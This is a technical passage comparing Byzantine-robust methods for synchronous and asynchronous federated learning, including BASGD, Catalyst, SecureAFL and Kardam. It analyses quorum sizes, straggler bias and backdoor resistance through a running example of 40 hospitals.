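Byzantine clients can increase the bias by answering quickly and taking places that honest clients would have filled. If all ten do so at m = 21, the server receives updates from only 11 of the 30 honest hospitals. When the 30 honest updates have a mean squared distance of G² from their average, the average of those 11 can differ from that average by as much as $\sqrt{19/11}\,G$, or about 1.3G. At m = 30, the server receives updates from 20 honest hospitals, and the limit is about 0.7G. The filter adds its own error to this.

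Meta's *Papaya* (2021) shows how large the effect can be without any attack. It reports on a language model trained on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. In one version, the server selected 30% more phones than it needed and discarded the slowest, losing about 23% of the updates. A server that waits for 30 of 40 hospitals leaves out a similar share. The table shows the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, after a million client updates.

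| | All clients | Clients with the most data (99th percentile) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for every selected phone | 68.4 | 47.8 | 130.6 hours |
| Discarding the slowest | 73.0 | 73.2 | 18.6 hours |

Training was seven times as fast, but the model became much worse for people with a lot of data. The slowest phones often had the most training examples, so the server kept discarding the updates that would have helped those people most.

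Slow phones may also be older and cheaper. Hard and colleagues at Google warn that speech models trained without them could make more errors on some dialects. They simulated an extreme case in which 3,400 clients trained a model to recognise handwritten characters, and only 800 slow clients had any examples of the digits 0 to 4. Existing methods learned poorly from severely delayed clients.

In one of the new methods that Hard and colleagues propose, the server updates the model with the fastest clients' work and stores each round's combined update. When a straggler reports, the server adds the late update to the stored one for that round. It then applies a stored update to the current model to make a "teacher", and later clients train partly to match the teacher's outputs. This improved accuracy for the slow clients. If some clients were Byzantine, the server would have to filter the late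 updates too, since an attacker could report late on purpose.

Reusing a missing client's last update is a simpler remedy, but it fails if the client never returns. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) separates the resulting error into two parts. One comes from delays among active clients. The other, which does not vanish, comes from departed clients, whose last gradients stay fixed while the model changes.

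Attackers can also choose whose data go missing. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes attacks that slow clients down or withdraw them at critical stages of training, and suggests tracking dropout patterns over time. An attacker can slow an honest hospital's connection without controlling the hospital, so the bound f does not limit how many hospitals can be slowed this way.

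### Redundancy with stragglers

Leaving clients out does little harm if the remaining clients' data lead to nearly the same model. In *Impact of redundancy in resilient distributed optimization and learning*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2022) turned this into a condition that covers both Byzantine clients and stragglers. With n clients, of which up to f are Byzantine and up to s are stragglers, the best model for any n−f clients must lie within a distance ε of the best model for any smaller group of at least n−s−2f clients drawn from them.

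If the server waits for all 40 hospitals, the requirement is the approximate redundancy condition from the previous section, under which any 20 hospitals must nearly determine the right model. If it waits for 30, any 10 must nearly determine the model, and if it waits for 21, each hospital must do so on its own.

Liu and colleagues analysed a filter that discards the f longest gradients, for losses that curve upwards by at least γ in every direction and whose gradients change at a rate of at most μ. The final model then lies within

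$$\frac{4\mu(f+s)}{\alpha\gamma}\,\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha=\frac{(n-f)-2(\mu/\gamma)(f+s)}{n-s},$$

of the honest clients' best model, provided α is positive. This is a much stricter requirement than n ≥ 2f+s+1. Since μ is never smaller than γ, even the most favourable case needs n > 3f+2s. With 40 hospitals and f = 10, s can be at most four, so the server would have to wait for 36 updates when it can count on only 30. To cover s = f, the theorem needs more than 5f clients, or at least 51 hospitals.

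In the experiments, three of 20 clients were Byzantine, and each client had images from only two of ten classes. The server ignored up to ten late updates per round, more than the theorem covers, and still reached an accuracy comparable to waiting for everyone. Both accuracies were lower than in training without faults. But the simulation chose new stragglers at random in each round, so every client's data eventually entered the model. We can't tell from these results how the method would do if the same clients were always slow.

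Accepting older gradients can shorten the wait further. In their 2021 paper, the same researchers concluded that gradients up to τ rounds old would not increase the bound on the final error when no client is Byzantine. In the 2022 version, the bound grows with τ.

### Checking each update as it arrives

All the counts so far assume that the server can judge updates only by comparing them with one another. *dSTAR* (Yan, Chaudhari and Kleinrock, 2024) gives the server a trusted dataset, so it can test each gradient on arrival. The server waits for the first k gradients that pass the test.

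1. In the first round, the server waits for all workers and takes the coordinate-wise median of their gradients. It also computes a gradient $g_v$ on its trusted data.
2. It records the median's distance from $g_v$, using $\lVert g-g_v\rVert^2/\lVert g_v\rVert$, and its alignment with $g_v$, using $\langle g,g_v\rangle/\lVert g_v\rVert^2$.
3. In each later round, it computes a new $g_v$ and the same two values for every gradient that arrives. It accepts a gradient that is no farther away and no less aligned than the first round's median was.
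4. It averages the accepted gradients once it has k of them, or once all workers have answered.

The experiments used 25 workers and k = 8. Of the workers, 35% were Byzantine and answered almost instantly. Without trusted data, the server would need at least 17 updates for f = 8. All eight accepted gradients could in principle be Byzantine, but each would have to pass the test. A round took 3.79 seconds on average, compared with 7.62 seconds for methods that wait for every worker.

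On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, dSTAR reached about 89% accuracy under both attacks. On CIFAR-10 it reached about 91% under both. The best competitor reached 93.5% under one of the CIFAR-10 attacks, but no competitor exceeded 47% under the other. Using only eight gradients lowered accuracy even without an attack, with dSTAR reaching 91.2% on CIFAR-10 compared with 94.3% for plain averaging.

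The method still needs a deadline in the first round, and in any later round when fewer than k gradients pass, because a silent worker can then hold up training. The test also works best when honest gradients resemble the server's own, and in these experiments every worker had a random sample of all classes. A hospital whose patients differ from those in the trusted dataset might fail the test in every round, even if it answers quickly.

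## Asynchronous servers that still collect a quorum

A server without trusted data can evaluate an update only by comparing it with others, so it must hold several at once. But machine-learning researchers call training asynchronous when clients never wait for each other and updates arrive one at a time. In a common compromise, clients work at their own pace while the server collects their updates in a buffer before changing the model.

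*Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues, 2021) introduced FedBuff, a widely used method of this kind. Whenever one client finishes training, another starts, so the number of active clients stays roughly constant. The server stores incoming updates in a buffer. Once the buffer holds K updates, the server averages them, applies the result to the model and empties the buffer. K = 10 worked well in all the tests, and FedBuff was 3.3 times as efficient as synchronous training. The buffer also limits staleness, because the model changes only once per K updates. With K = 10, an update that would be 50 versions old if the server applied each update separately is at most five versions old.

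FedBuff takes a plain average, so it gives no protection against Byzantine clients. It was designed for a different threat, a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn about clients' data from their updates. For this reason it is compatible with secure aggregation, which uses cryptography or special hardware to reveal only the combined update. This makes filtering harder, because a filter has to compare the separate updates and would therefore have to run inside the protected hardware or under the encryption.

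Replacing FedBuff's average with a median would not be enough either, because the median needs updates from different clients and a fast client may return several times before the buffer fills. Honest fast clients gain influence in the same way. For example, a hospital that trains in one hour can contribute ten times as often as one that needs ten hours. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* shows that buffering does not remove this bias. Waiting for every client would remove it, but would make training synchronous again.

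### BASGD: a median across buffers

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) deals with repeated updates by using several buffers. The method, BASGD, works as follows.

1. The server sets up B buffers and assigns each client to one of them. With 15 clients and five buffers, clients 0, 5 and 10 share the first buffer.
2. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the average in that client's buffer and immediately sends the client the newest model.
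3. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the B averages (or applies another robust rule), updates the model and empties all the buffers.

The server needs to store only one vector per buffer. If buffer b has received N−1 gradients with average $h_b$, a new gradient g changes the average to

$$h_b\ \leftarrow\ \frac{(N-1)\,h_b+g}{N}.$$

One Byzantine gradient can completely spoil its buffer's average. But all of a client's gradients go into the same buffer, so each Byzantine client can spoil only one buffer, however many gradients it sends. Thus f Byzantine clients can spoil at most f buffers, and fewer if some share a buffer. With B = 2f+1, at least f+1 buffers contain only honest gradients. By the earlier argument for single numbers, each coordinate of the median then stays within the range of the honest averages.

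With f = 10, the 40 hospitals need 21 buffers, of which 19 have two hospitals each and two have one. In the worst case, each of the ten Byzantine hospitals shares a buffer with an honest one. The server then has eleven clean buffers with gradients from 20 honest hospitals, and the gradients from the other ten honest hospitals are lost because they are averaged with Byzantine ones.

BASGD waits until every buffer has a gradient, which can take much longer than waiting for any 21 hospitals. If one hospital has a buffer to itself, the server may still be waiting for it after the other 39 have answered, and training stops if that hospital never answers.

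To prevent this, the server runs a timer. If it has not updated the model for Δ seconds, it empties all the buffers and reassigns clients to them evenly, using only the clients that have answered since the last update. It has to empty the buffers because a Byzantine client could otherwise leave one gradient in its old buffer, send another to its new one, and corrupt both.

The reassignment can fill every buffer only if at least 2f+1 clients are still answering. Since f Byzantine clients may stay silent, the system again needs n ≥ 3f+1. Even then, a Byzantine client could answer until it has a buffer to itself and then fall silent, making the server wait another Δ seconds. A shorter Δ reduces this delay but makes the server discard honest gradients more often.

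Very late clients are a bigger problem for BASGD than for a server that ignores them. Yang and Li's convergence theorems assume a limit on staleness, and honest clients that exceed it count together with the Byzantine ones. If h honest clients may exceed the limit, the server needs 2(f+h)+1 buffers for the median. Such a client counts as an error, not an erasure, because its old gradient enters a buffer and can distort the server's update. With f = 10 and h = 5, the server needs 31 buffers, although only 30 of the 40 hospitals are sure to answer.

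Adding buffers beyond the minimum improves the guarantee only a little. For f = 10, one factor in Yang and Li's error bound falls from 12.0 with 21 buffers to 10.0 with 25, but rises again to 11.8 with 40. With more buffers, the server also updates the model less often. In experiments without an attack, accuracy fell as the number of buffers rose.

Those experiments used 30 clients and CIFAR-10. The server had ten buffers against three Byzantine clients and 15 against six, slightly more than the required seven and 13. BASGD did much better than Kardam, an earlier method that filters each gradient on arrival, when Byzantine clients added noise to their gradients or multiplied them by −10. With momentum, it also worked against attackers that used the honest clients' latest messages to design their own. A full training run of BASGD with momentum and a trimmed mean took 1,191 seconds, only slightly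 longer than the 1,172 for plain asynchronous training. But every client held a random share of the same data, so these results are weak evidence of how BASGD would perform across hospitals with different patients.

### Catalyst: a quorum for each version of the model

Cox and colleagues' method, Catalyst, counts distinct clients directly. The server numbers the versions of the model and collects a separate set of updates for each. Below, $a$ is the number of the newest version and $G_a$ is that version. Each client returns its whole trained model, not only the change.

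1. The server sends the first model to all clients. It records which version each client is working on, so a client cannot pass off its update as belonging to another version. It accepts one update per client and version.
2. A client that returns an update on the newest version waits for the next one. A late client receives the newest model immediately, and the server puts its update aside for checking.
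3. When 2f+1 clients have returned updates on the newest version, the server clusters, clips and averages these and adds noise, as in FLAME. The result is $\bar W_a$.
4. For each recent version i with late updates, the server repeats the clustering on all the updates for that version, early and late together. It averages the late updates that pass, which gives $\bar W_i$.
5. It combines these results into the new model $G_{a+1}$ and sends it to the waiting clients.

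Step 4 compares a late update only with updates that other clients computed from the same model, so staleness alone doesn't make an honest update look unusual. A Byzantine client gains little by being late on purpose, because it still has only one update per version. Ten of the first 21 updates may be Byzantine, but once nine more honest hospitals have answered, the Byzantine share falls to ten of 30. The server may also identify an honest update that it wrongly rejected the first time, and Cox and colleagues note that it can then still use that update. When the server clips late updates, it reuses the limit from the first 2f+1 updates for that version, because late updates could otherwise gain too much weight.

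The new model is

$$G_{a+1}=\bar W_a+\sum_{i=a-K+1}^{a-1}\frac{\alpha}{a-i}\cdot\frac{p_i}{n}\cdot\eta\,(\bar W_i-G_i).$$

K is now the number of recent versions for which the server accepts updates, $p_i$ is the number of newly arrived late updates for version i, η is the learning rate, and α/(a−i) is the staleness discount. The formula above has a plus sign before the sum, where Cox and colleagues print a minus sign. By their definitions, $\bar W_i-G_i$ is the direction in which clients improved the old model, so subtracting it would undo the clients' training.

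The experiments used α = 1 and K = 5, so an update may be at most four versions late. With 40 hospitals, an update that is one version late has a weight of η/40, and one that is two versions late has η/80. If all 21 punctual updates pass the filter, each has a weight of 1/21. With η = 1, the value Cox and colleagues used for text, a hospital that is one version late has about half the influence of a punctual one. With η = 0.05, their value for MNIST, it has about a fortieth. Catalyst therefore accepts the slow hospitals' updates, but depending on the learning rate, they may have little effect on the model.

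A server can also check late updates without waiting for others based on the same model version. *AsyncFilter* (Kang and Li, 2024) extends FedBuff-like servers to predict what updates at each level of staleness should look like and score the received updates against that prediction. The server then sorts them into three clusters to reject poisoned updates while tolerating honest ones from unusual data. This raised accuracy under attack by up to 39% on CINIC-10, a set of small images, and by up to 7% on MNIST.

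### Catalyst's experiments

Cox and colleagues trained models with 40 clients, ten of them Byzantine. The image data differed between clients, while the text data did not. The Byzantine clients either sent random noise or multiplied their updates by −10. Each table cell gives the results after a fixed training time without an attack, with noise and with inverted updates, in that order. Accuracies are percentages, and lower perplexity is better. An asterisk marks runs that ended before the time limit.

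| Method | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAsync (no filter) | 62.1 / 25.5 / 10.0 | 50.4 / 10.0* / 10.0* | 1,507 / 18,335* / no valid result |
| Kardam | 92.0 / 48.0* / 36.0* | 64.8 / 10.0* / 10.1* | 1,341 / 18,508* / no valid result |
| BASGD | 66.9 / 86.8 / 82.0 | 42.8 / 55.5 / 39.3 | 1,062 / 1,854 / 1,878 |
| Catalyst | 89.4 / 92.0 / 92.0 | 64.6 / 62.2 / 68.7 | 1,060 / 1,203 / 1,509 |

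Catalyst was the best method under both attacks on all three datasets. Surprisingly, BASGD was about 20 points more accurate on MNIST under the noise attack than without any attack, and Catalyst did better on CIFAR-10 with inverted updates than without. This is probably because f was 0 in the runs without an attack, so BASGD had a single buffer and Catalyst waited for only two updates. With f = 10, BASGD had 21 buffers and Catalyst waited for 21 updates, which average out far more noise. The runs without an attack therefore don't measure how much accuracy is lost by protecting against ten Byzantine clients when nobody attacks.

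The attacks were also milder than the theory allows. Cox and colleagues drew all clients' computing times from the same distribution, with a mean of 100 seconds and a standard deviation of 20. If attackers are no faster than other clients, a quorum of 21 contains about five Byzantine updates on average. Under the paper's threat model, Byzantine clients can answer arbitrarily fast, so all ten could be among the first 21.

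In a separate test on MNIST, attackers tried to plant a backdoor. It worked on 0.5% of the targeted images with Catalyst, compared with 12.7% with Kardam, 34.4% with BASGD and 98.5% with FedAsync. Catalyst's accuracy on ordinary images was 97.0%, compared with 97.8% for training without Byzantine clients.

Cox and colleagues also adapted FLAME to proceed with the first 2f+1 updates and ignore all later ones. It did worse than Catalyst when f was small compared with the number of clients, which is when ignoring late clients is most harmful. With 40 clients and f = 2, for example, the server proceeds after five updates and may ignore the other 35. It could safely wait for up to 38, but the comparison did not include FLAME with a larger quorum. We can't tell how much of Catalyst's advantage comes from using late updates and how much comes from FLAME stopping at the minimum.

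### How many clients Catalyst needs

*Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* gives several client counts that seem to disagree. In the text, Catalyst needs at least 2f+1 clients to tolerate f Byzantine ones. In the table comparing it with other methods, it needs more than 3f. A comment in the algorithm allows any quorum from 2f+1 to n−f, which is possible only if the total number of clients, n, is at least 3f+1.

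The counts are compatible if they are based on different assumptions about whether clients can fail to send updates. With exactly 2f+1 clients, the server needs an update from every client, including the Byzantine ones. This works if Byzantine clients always send an update, whatever it contains. The comparison table lists FLAME as needing more than 2f clients under this assumption, which it describes as "Byzantine but no omission faults".

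If Byzantine clients can stay silent, 2f+1 clients are not enough. With 21 hospitals and f = 10, one silent hospital would stop training permanently, because Catalyst has no deadline after which the server continues without it. Like any server that cannot distinguish silent clients from slow ones, Catalyst needs n ≥ 3f+1 in this case.

With that many clients, training always continues as long as honest clients eventually answer. The server keeps the same model version until it has a quorum of updates. Clients that have answered wait, and late clients receive this version as soon as they return. All n−f honest clients therefore eventually send an update on it, which is enough for a quorum.

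Cox and colleagues raised the Byzantine share among 60 clients to about 45% and found that Catalyst's accuracy on MNIST hardly changed, while Kardam's fell quickly and BASGD's began to fall behind near the end. At 45%, 27 clients are Byzantine and 33 are honest, but the quorum of 2f+1 is 55. At least 22 attackers therefore have to answer in every round, or training stops. The test measures resistance to false updates, and the attackers could have done more damage by sending nothing. If Byzantine clients can stay silent, a server with 60 clients can tolerate at most 19 of them, just under a third.

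Even 3f+1 clients only ensure that the server can proceed. FLAME's clustering needs 4f updates to guarantee that honest updates outnumber Byzantine ones in the largest cluster. To be sure of receiving 4f updates, the server needs n−f ≥ 4f, which means at least 5f clients. With f = 10, that is 50 hospitals. The paper's main experiments had 40 clients and used the smallest quorum.

### SecureAFL: a quorum of estimates

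The server in *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model whenever one update arrives, without waiting for others. It fills the other places in the quorum with estimates of what the absent clients would have sent.

The server keeps a history of models and of each client's updates. Suppose client k last sent the gradient $g_k^{v}$ for model version v, and the model has since moved from $w^{v}$ to $w^{t}$. The server estimates the client's current gradient as

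$$\hat g_k^{\,t}=g_k^{v}+H_k^t\,(w^{t}-w^{v}),$$

where $H_k^t$ describes how the client's gradient changes as the model changes. In a model with one parameter, suppose the client's last gradient was 4 at w = 10, and its history suggests that the gradient changes by 0.5 for each unit of w. If the model is now at w = 8, the estimate is 4 + 0.5 × (8−10) = 3. For large models, $H_k^t$ would be an enormous matrix, so the server approximates its effect from the last few changes, using a standard method called L-BFGS.

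When client i's update arrives, the server proceeds in four steps.

1. It divides the change in the client's gradient since its previous update by the change in the model between the two.
2. It accepts the update if this ratio is no higher than the 80th percentile of all the ratios recorded so far.
3. It estimates the gradients of the other n−1 clients.
4. It takes the coordinate-wise median of the estimates, together with the new update if it accepted it, and applies the result to the model.

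The test in step 2 is meant to catch abrupt changes, but its cutoff is a percentile, so if the ratios of honest updates stay similar over time, the server rejects about a fifth of them even when nobody attacks. A hospital whose patients change suddenly may also look suspicious. Shen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* that differences in data and devices undermine checks like this, which rely on updates being similar to each other or consistent over time.

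The guarantee depends on the median. Each client contributes at most one vector, received or estimated, so at most f vectors come from Byzantine clients. Estimates of those clients' gradients can also be harmful, because the server derives them from false updates. The server may reject the new update, so only n−1 vectors are guaranteed. The median needs at least 2f+1, so n must be at least 2f+2. For f = 10, 22 hospitals are enough. The server doesn't need a value for f to compute the median.

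This is well below 3f+1, although SecureAFL never waits for any client. The earlier lower bound applies to a server that has only the current round's updates, whereas SecureAFL also uses clients' earlier updates. But the guarantee is weaker, because the median is only certain to lie within the range of the *estimated* honest gradients, which may be far from the true ones. If ten of the twelve honest hospitals stop answering, the server still has 22 vectors, but ten of the twelve honest ones are extrapolated from increasingly old gradients. If a hospital has never answered, the formula has no gradient to extrapolate from.

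Gao and colleagues' convergence theorem handles this by assumption. It assumes that the estimates have a mean squared error of at most ε² and that no update is more than τ versions old. After many rounds, the average squared gradient is then at most 4E², where

$$E^2\ \le\ C\,\bigl(G^2+\varepsilon^2+\sigma^2+L^2\eta^2\tau^2R^2\bigr).$$

As before, G² measures how much honest clients' gradients differ, σ² is the sampling noise, and L limits how quickly gradients change. R limits the length of the vectors that enter the median, and C comes from the median's accuracy. So an error remains if the estimates are wrong, even with no sampling noise and identical data. A client that stays silent forever does not automatically satisfy either assumption.

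Gao and colleagues measured the error of the estimates on Fashion-MNIST. Early in training, between rounds 200 and 300, the error averaged 81% of the length of the true update, and it fell to 59% by the end. Estimating zero for every client would give an error of 100%, so the estimates contain useful information but are rough. When the server used only the estimates and ignored the updates it received, the model misclassified 41% of test images even without an attack, compared with 12% for the full method.

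The main experiments used 50 clients, ten of them malicious, for the datasets in the following table. In Zeno++ and AFLGuard, the server has a small trusted dataset, here 100 clean examples. The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified without an attack and under an adaptive attack, which was the hardest attack in the study for most methods on Fashion-MNIST.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
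|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain asynchronous training | 12 | 90 | 22 | 86 |
| BASGD | 14 | 90 | 29 | 89 |
| Zeno++ | 17 | 33 | 23 | 32 |
| AFLGuard | 22 | 35 | 25 | 37 |
| SecureAFL | 12 | 18 | 23 | 35 |

SecureAFL had by far the lowest error on Fashion-MNIST under this attack, and on CIFAR-10 its error was close to that of Zeno++, which needs trusted data. Five backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded at most 10% of the time against SecureAFL, compared with 43% to 100% against BASGD. On Fashion-MNIST, SecureAFL still had the lowest error of the methods tested when 40% of the clients were malicious. The comparison did not include Catalyst, which Gao and colleagues class as semi-asynchronous because its server waits for a batch of updates.

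The simulation suited SecureAFL in one respect, because no client was permanently slow or silent. The server picked one of the 50 clients at random in each round, so every client reported about once in 50 rounds and the server regularly replaced its estimates with real updates. Raising the maximum delay from 5 to 50 rounds hardly affected SecureAFL, but this only meant that clients could train on older models, and the server still chose all clients equally often.

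Storage may limit the method before accuracy does. For every client, the server keeps several vectors, each as long as the model. This took less than half a gigabyte for the small network in the tests. With 40 hospitals, three stored difference vectors per hospital and a billion parameters of four bytes each, it would take about 480 gigabytes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this stored history also lets the server infer more about each client's data.

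The earlier remedy of reusing each client's latest gradient unchanged is a simpler use of memory. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* proposes averaging these stored gradients whenever a new one arrives, which gives slow clients the same weight as fast ones but does not protect against false updates. OIST's *New federated learning algorithm enables private, robust, and fast AI development* describes a robust version, in which the server combines fresh gradients with stored ones from clients that did not take part in the round.

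Stored gradients help most when Byzantine clients happen to be the majority in a round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that no rule can reliably filter such a round if the server has only that round's messages, even when most clients overall are honest. If the server stores a vector for every client, it can include the system's honest majority in every round. But it also keeps false gradients from Byzantine clients that have since left, and must filter them again at every model update.

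## Servers that apply each update on arrival

SecureAFL can take a median at every arrival only because its server estimates the other clients' updates. In plain asynchronous training, the server applies each new update, sends the changed model back to the client and waits for the next update. It therefore has only one update at a time (m = 1), and no rule can filter that update by comparing it with others that arrived. The server can only set limits on a longer run of updates, many of which may come from the same client.

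Suppose only one of 40 hospitals is Byzantine, but it sends an update every second, while the fastest honest hospital needs ten hours to send one. The server applies 36,000 false updates before the first honest one. BASGD and Catalyst prevent this flooding attack by giving each client at most one place in the quorum, but a server without a quorum needs some other defence.

### One fast client is enough

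Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, proved that no training method can guarantee convergence, even with f = 1, if honest updates can be arbitrarily late and the server accepts any number of updates in a row from one client. The proof uses the flooding attack. A Byzantine client that always answers first may supply every update the server accepts, so it can steer the model wherever it likes.

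Damaskinos and colleagues also argue that a method without these limits could solve asynchronous Byzantine consensus, which a 1985 theorem rules out. This argument is less convincing because the theorem concerns deterministic protocols, whereas training uses random batches, and Bracha and Toueg's protocols use randomness to reach such agreement. The first argument is enough if the server cannot recognise a bad direction, though a server with trusted data sometimes can.

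Nobody can limit the delays in an asynchronous system, so Damaskinos and colleagues limit successive updates instead. Their method, Kardam, passes each gradient through two filters before applying it.

### Kardam's two filters

The Lipschitz filter checks whether a gradient has changed too abruptly. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. For each client p, Kardam records how much the client's gradient changed between its last two reports, relative to the change in the model it was working on:

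$$\hat K_p=\frac{\lVert g_p-g_p^{\text{prev}}\rVert}{\lVert w_p-w_p^{\text{prev}}\rVert}.$$

When a new gradient g arrives, the server calculates a similar ratio from the last gradient it applied, $g_{\text{last}}$, and the step the model has just taken:

$$\frac{\lVert g-g_{\text{last}}\rVert}{\lVert w^{t}-w^{t-1}\rVert}.$$

The server sets aside the f highest of the clients' recorded ratios and accepts the gradient if this ratio is no higher than the largest one left. With 40 hospitals and f = 10, the cutoff is the 30th smallest of the 40 ratios. If the last gradient was 4 and moved a one-parameter model by 0.4, a new gradient of 3.8 has a ratio of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, while a Byzantine gradient of −40 has a ratio of 44/0.4 = 110.

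The frequency filter limits flooding. The server keeps a list of the clients that sent the last 2f accepted gradients. When a new gradient arrives, the server adds its sender to the list and rejects the gradient if any f clients together hold more than f of the 2f+1 places.

At most f clients are Byzantine, and no f clients contribute more than f of any 2f+1 consecutive accepted gradients, so at least f+1 of those gradients come from honest clients. Damaskinos and colleagues state this as a lemma.

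The rule implies that all 2f+1 gradients in the list must come from different clients. Suppose one client held two places. If at least f clients appear in the list, that client and any f−1 others hold at least 2 + (f−1) = f+1 places, which the rule forbids. If fewer than f clients appear, they hold all 2f+1 places, which is also forbidden. With f = 10, after the server accepts a gradient from one hospital, it must accept gradients from 20 other hospitals before it can accept another from the first.

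Kardam therefore still hears from 2f+1 distinct clients, but one after another. This makes the total number of clients matter again. If the ten Byzantine hospitals stay silent, the server depends on the others:

- With 40 hospitals, 30 still answer. The last 20 to have a gradient accepted must wait, so any of the other ten can go next.
- With 31 hospitals, 21 still answer, and only one of them can go next. They report in a fixed rotation, and the server has to wait for each in turn, however slow it is.
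- With 30 hospitals, 20 still answer. Once each has had a gradient accepted, none can go next, and training stops.

The minimum is n ≥ 3f+1, as for a server that waits for a quorum, though the sources differ slightly. The convergence theorem in the paper requires n > 3f+1, a poster by Damaskinos and colleagues allows n ≥ 3f, and their experiments use n = 3f+1, with ten clients and f = 3. At n = 3f, the frequency filter can block training, as in the last example. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may be too harsh and can lead to a shuffled round-robin schedule, in which clients take turns.

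An honest majority over time also gives less protection than an honest majority within a quorum. A median can ignore ten bad values among 21. Kardam applies every gradient it accepts, so the ten bad ones move the model too, and only the Lipschitz filter has to limit the harm they do. Under the theorem, an accepted gradient points on average in roughly the same direction as the true one, but only while the true gradient is large compared with the sampling noise. The theorem also assumes that every honest client's gradient is correct on average for the whole system, which isn't true for hospitals with different patients.

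Accepted gradients may still be very old, so Kardam gives older ones less weight. With one of the formulas tested, exp(−0.2τ), a gradient computed τ = 12 updates ago has about 9% of the weight of a fresh one. In simulations where gradients were 12 updates old on average, training diverged without this reduction.

### How many honest gradients Kardam rejects

Because the Lipschitz cutoff leaves out the f highest clients, it should reject a share of about f/n when nobody attacks. Under the most damaging attack, Byzantine clients send gradients with very low ratios, which pass the filter but hardly change the model. They push f honest clients above the cutoff, so only n−2f of the n−f clients that pass are useful. Damaskinos and colleagues summarise this as

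$$\frac{n-2f}{n-f}\ \le\ \text{useful share}\ \le\ \frac{n-f}{n}.$$

For 40 hospitals and f = 10, the useful share is between 67% and 75%. In the paper's tests with ten clients, f = 3 and no attack, Kardam rejected 19.6% or 27.9% of gradients, depending on how strongly it discounted old ones. When three clients sent their gradients multiplied by −10, Kardam rejected them all, but the paper does not give the share of honest gradients it rejected in that test.

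Yang and Li measured that share in *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* and found it much higher than the theory predicts. They ran the same attack with three Byzantine clients among 30 and varied the f that Kardam assumes.

| Assumed f | Honest gradients rejected | Of which by the frequency filter | Of which by the Lipschitz filter | Byzantine gradients rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
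| 3 | 51.1% | 10.1% | 41.0% | 51.1% |
| 8 | 56.5% | 28.3% | 28.3% | 56.4% |
| 14 | 89.1% | 85.1% | 3.9% | 89.1% |

(The two middle columns give shares of all honest gradients.)

Kardam rejected honest and Byzantine gradients at the same rate, so in this test it did no better than rejecting at random. Kardam's guarantee doesn't cover the last row, since f = 14 requires at least 43 clients. In that row, the frequency filter requires any 29 consecutive gradients to come from 29 different clients, so at most two of the 30 clients can go next.

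*Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) reports that under the same attack, Kardam rejected an even higher share of honest gradients, nearly 99%, along with all the Byzantine ones. The resulting model was worse than one trained only on a small dataset held by the server. But Kardam can tolerate at most three Byzantine clients out of ten, and these experiments had four or eight, so Yang and Li's first two rows are fairer evidence.

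Xie and colleagues partly blame an assumption that at least f+1 of any 2f+1 gradients *received* in a row are honest. They rightly call this unrealistic, but Kardam's lemma is only about *accepted* gradients, and the frequency filter enforces it. A more likely explanation is that the two ratios in the Lipschitz filter are not comparable. The client's ratio usually covers many updates to the model, made between two of that client's reports, whereas the server's ratio covers a single step. Suppose sampling noise alone makes two honest gradients differ by 1. If the model moved by 4 between a client's reports, this noise adds 0.25 to the client's recorded ratio. If the model moved by 0.4 in the last step, the noise adds 2.5 to the server's ratio, which can be enough to make an honest gradient fail. The server's ratio also uses gradients from two different clients, so differences between their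 data would raise it further.

### Byzantine updates instead of Byzantine clients

Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, assume a limit on the Byzantine share of updates rather than of clients. The two shares are equal in a synchronous round, where every client contributes once, but they can differ widely in asynchronous training. If 10 Byzantine hospitals report every hour and 30 honest ones report every four hours, the Byzantine hospitals are a quarter of the total but send 57% of the updates. If 25 of the 40 hospitals were Byzantine but reported every four hours, and the 15 honest ones reported every hour, only 29% of the updates would be Byzantine.

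Dahan and Levy therefore drop the limit on Byzantine clients. They assume instead that, for some fixed λ < 1/2 and every t, at most λt of the first t updates come from Byzantine clients. Taken literally, this requires the first two updates to come from honest clients, because 2λ < 1.

The server stores each client's latest vector $x_i$ and the number of updates $s_i$ that client has sent. When client $i$ sends an update, the server replaces $x_i$, adds one to $s_i$, and combines all the stored vectors with a weighted robust rule. It then updates the model without waiting for other clients.

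The weighted median works like the ordinary median but counts weight instead of clients. The server sorts the values and takes the first at which the accumulated weight exceeds half the total. Suppose one honest client has sent six updates and its latest value is 1.0, while two Byzantine clients have sent two updates each and their latest values are both 1,000. The ordinary median of the three latest values is 1,000, but the weighted median is 1.0 because the honest client has six tenths of the weight.

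In general, Dahan and Levy call a rule F weighted robust if, whenever honest clients hold at least a share 1−λ of the total weight,

$$\mathbb E\lVert F-\bar x_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2\ \le\ c_\lambda\,\rho^2,\qquad \bar x_{\mathcal H}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}s_i x_i}{\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}s_i},$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients and ρ² is the weighted average of their expected squared distances from $\bar x_{\mathcal H}$. The factor $c_\lambda$ has the same role as the robustness coefficient κ. For the weighted versions of the coordinate-wise and geometric medians it is, up to a constant,

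$$\Bigl(1+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\Bigr)^2 .$$

This is 2.25 for λ = 0.25, 9 for λ = 0.4, and 121 for λ = 10/21, the share when ten of 21 updates are Byzantine. A server can therefore filter updates when the Byzantine share is just below one half, but that does not ensure accuracy. The same is true of a quorum of 2f+1 updates.

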